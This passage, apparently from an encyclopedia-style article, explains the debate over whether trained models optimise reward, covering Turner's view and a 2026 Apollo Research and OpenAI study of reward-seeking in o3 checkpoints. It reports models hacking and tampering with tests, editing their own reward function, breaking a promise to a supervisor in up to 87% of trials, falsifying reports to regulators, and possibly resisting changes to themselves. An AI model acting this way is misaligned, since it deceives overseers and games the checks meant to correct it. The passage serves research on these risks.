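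AIXI's formula differs from the systems this argument describes. AIXI compares actions by their expected reward at every step, whereas a trained network contains whatever processes its training happened to strengthen. Turner allowed that some of these processes could concern reward, much as some people care about pleasure for its own sake, but expected such interests to be weak. In 2023 he added that the essay was about training methods that make well-rewarded actions more likely without using a model of the world.

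Turner has since withdrawn one of his 2022 arguments, that a system would acquire other goals before it knew what reward was. Language models have already read about reward before anyone starts training them with it, so that training can strengthen reward-related thinking from the start. In *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner therefore considers reward optimisers more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce one spontaneously.

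The follow-up also separates ordinary reward hacking, such as copying a test's expected answers into a program, from attempts to raise the reward number for its own sake. Turner thinks nearly all known cases are ordinary reward hacking. He cites Anthropic's experiment *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, which led a model step by step towards changing its own reward function. By his count, the model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

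Some readers doubted that the distinction matters much in practice. One thought that OpenAI's model o3 wants to "solve the task", which can include tampering with tests, but would not take over its reward signal if it could. Another found it quite plausible that models would care about reward itself, and cited drug addiction in people. Others noted that a model in ordinary use may have no reward signal to overwrite, unless its developers keep training it after release.

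### Testing whether models follow the grader

Whenever the grader (the automated process that scores a model's work) rewards doing the task, a model that wants to please the grader acts just like one that wants to do the task, so observing good behaviour cannot settle this disagreement. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader. It defined reward-seeking as how much these beliefs affect behaviour.

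Researchers gave two copies of a model further training on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. One copy's documents described a grader that prefers one style of computer code and users who prefer another, and the other copy's documents reversed those preferences. If each copy then writes code in the style its grader was described as preferring, the model is putting the grader's preference above the users'. The researchers used training documents because a capable model might recognise a preference stated in a prompt as a test and change its behaviour.

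To check the method, they trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, which the researchers attributed to its weak training.

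They then examined four checkpoints, or saved copies, from a capabilities-focused training run of o3 that included no safety training. They made 36 retrained versions of each checkpoint, covering three features of coding style and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the models' preference for the grader grew during training, though the growth was clear on some sets and uncertain on others. Preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little.

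A second experiment tested honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could then finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise, with each figure based on about 300 trials. In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite of what the grader preferred.

| What the model believed | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
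|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| The grader rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |

The late checkpoint had broken its promise at nearly the same high rate before it saw any of the documents, so the striking change was that it became honest when it believed the grader wanted honesty. A similar pattern appeared in a test where a model could falsify reports to regulators.

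The method also gave higher readings for models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on programming tests. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Other testers have also found AI systems exploiting flaws in the tests that score them.

These results count against a strong reading of Turner's view, on which thoughts about reward play little part in trained models. They don't show that the models are reward optimisers in his sense, because the experiments measured how far the models followed a grader's supposed preferences and didn't offer them a choice between the reward number and the task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the team's shorter account, gives the nearest example. A user asked a late checkpoint for a random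 odd number, while a stray block of text indicated that a grader would reward even ones, and the model answered 4. The researchers picked this example because it was striking, so it doesn't show how often models respond this way.

Reward-seeking in these models is also a matter of degree and can vary between kinds of task, whereas AIXI by definition maximises reward in every situation. The method does not distinguish a model that seeks the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect another goal, for example by avoiding changes to itself. A paperclip maximiser waiting for a chance to pursue its goal could produce the same figures as a model whose only goal was a high score.
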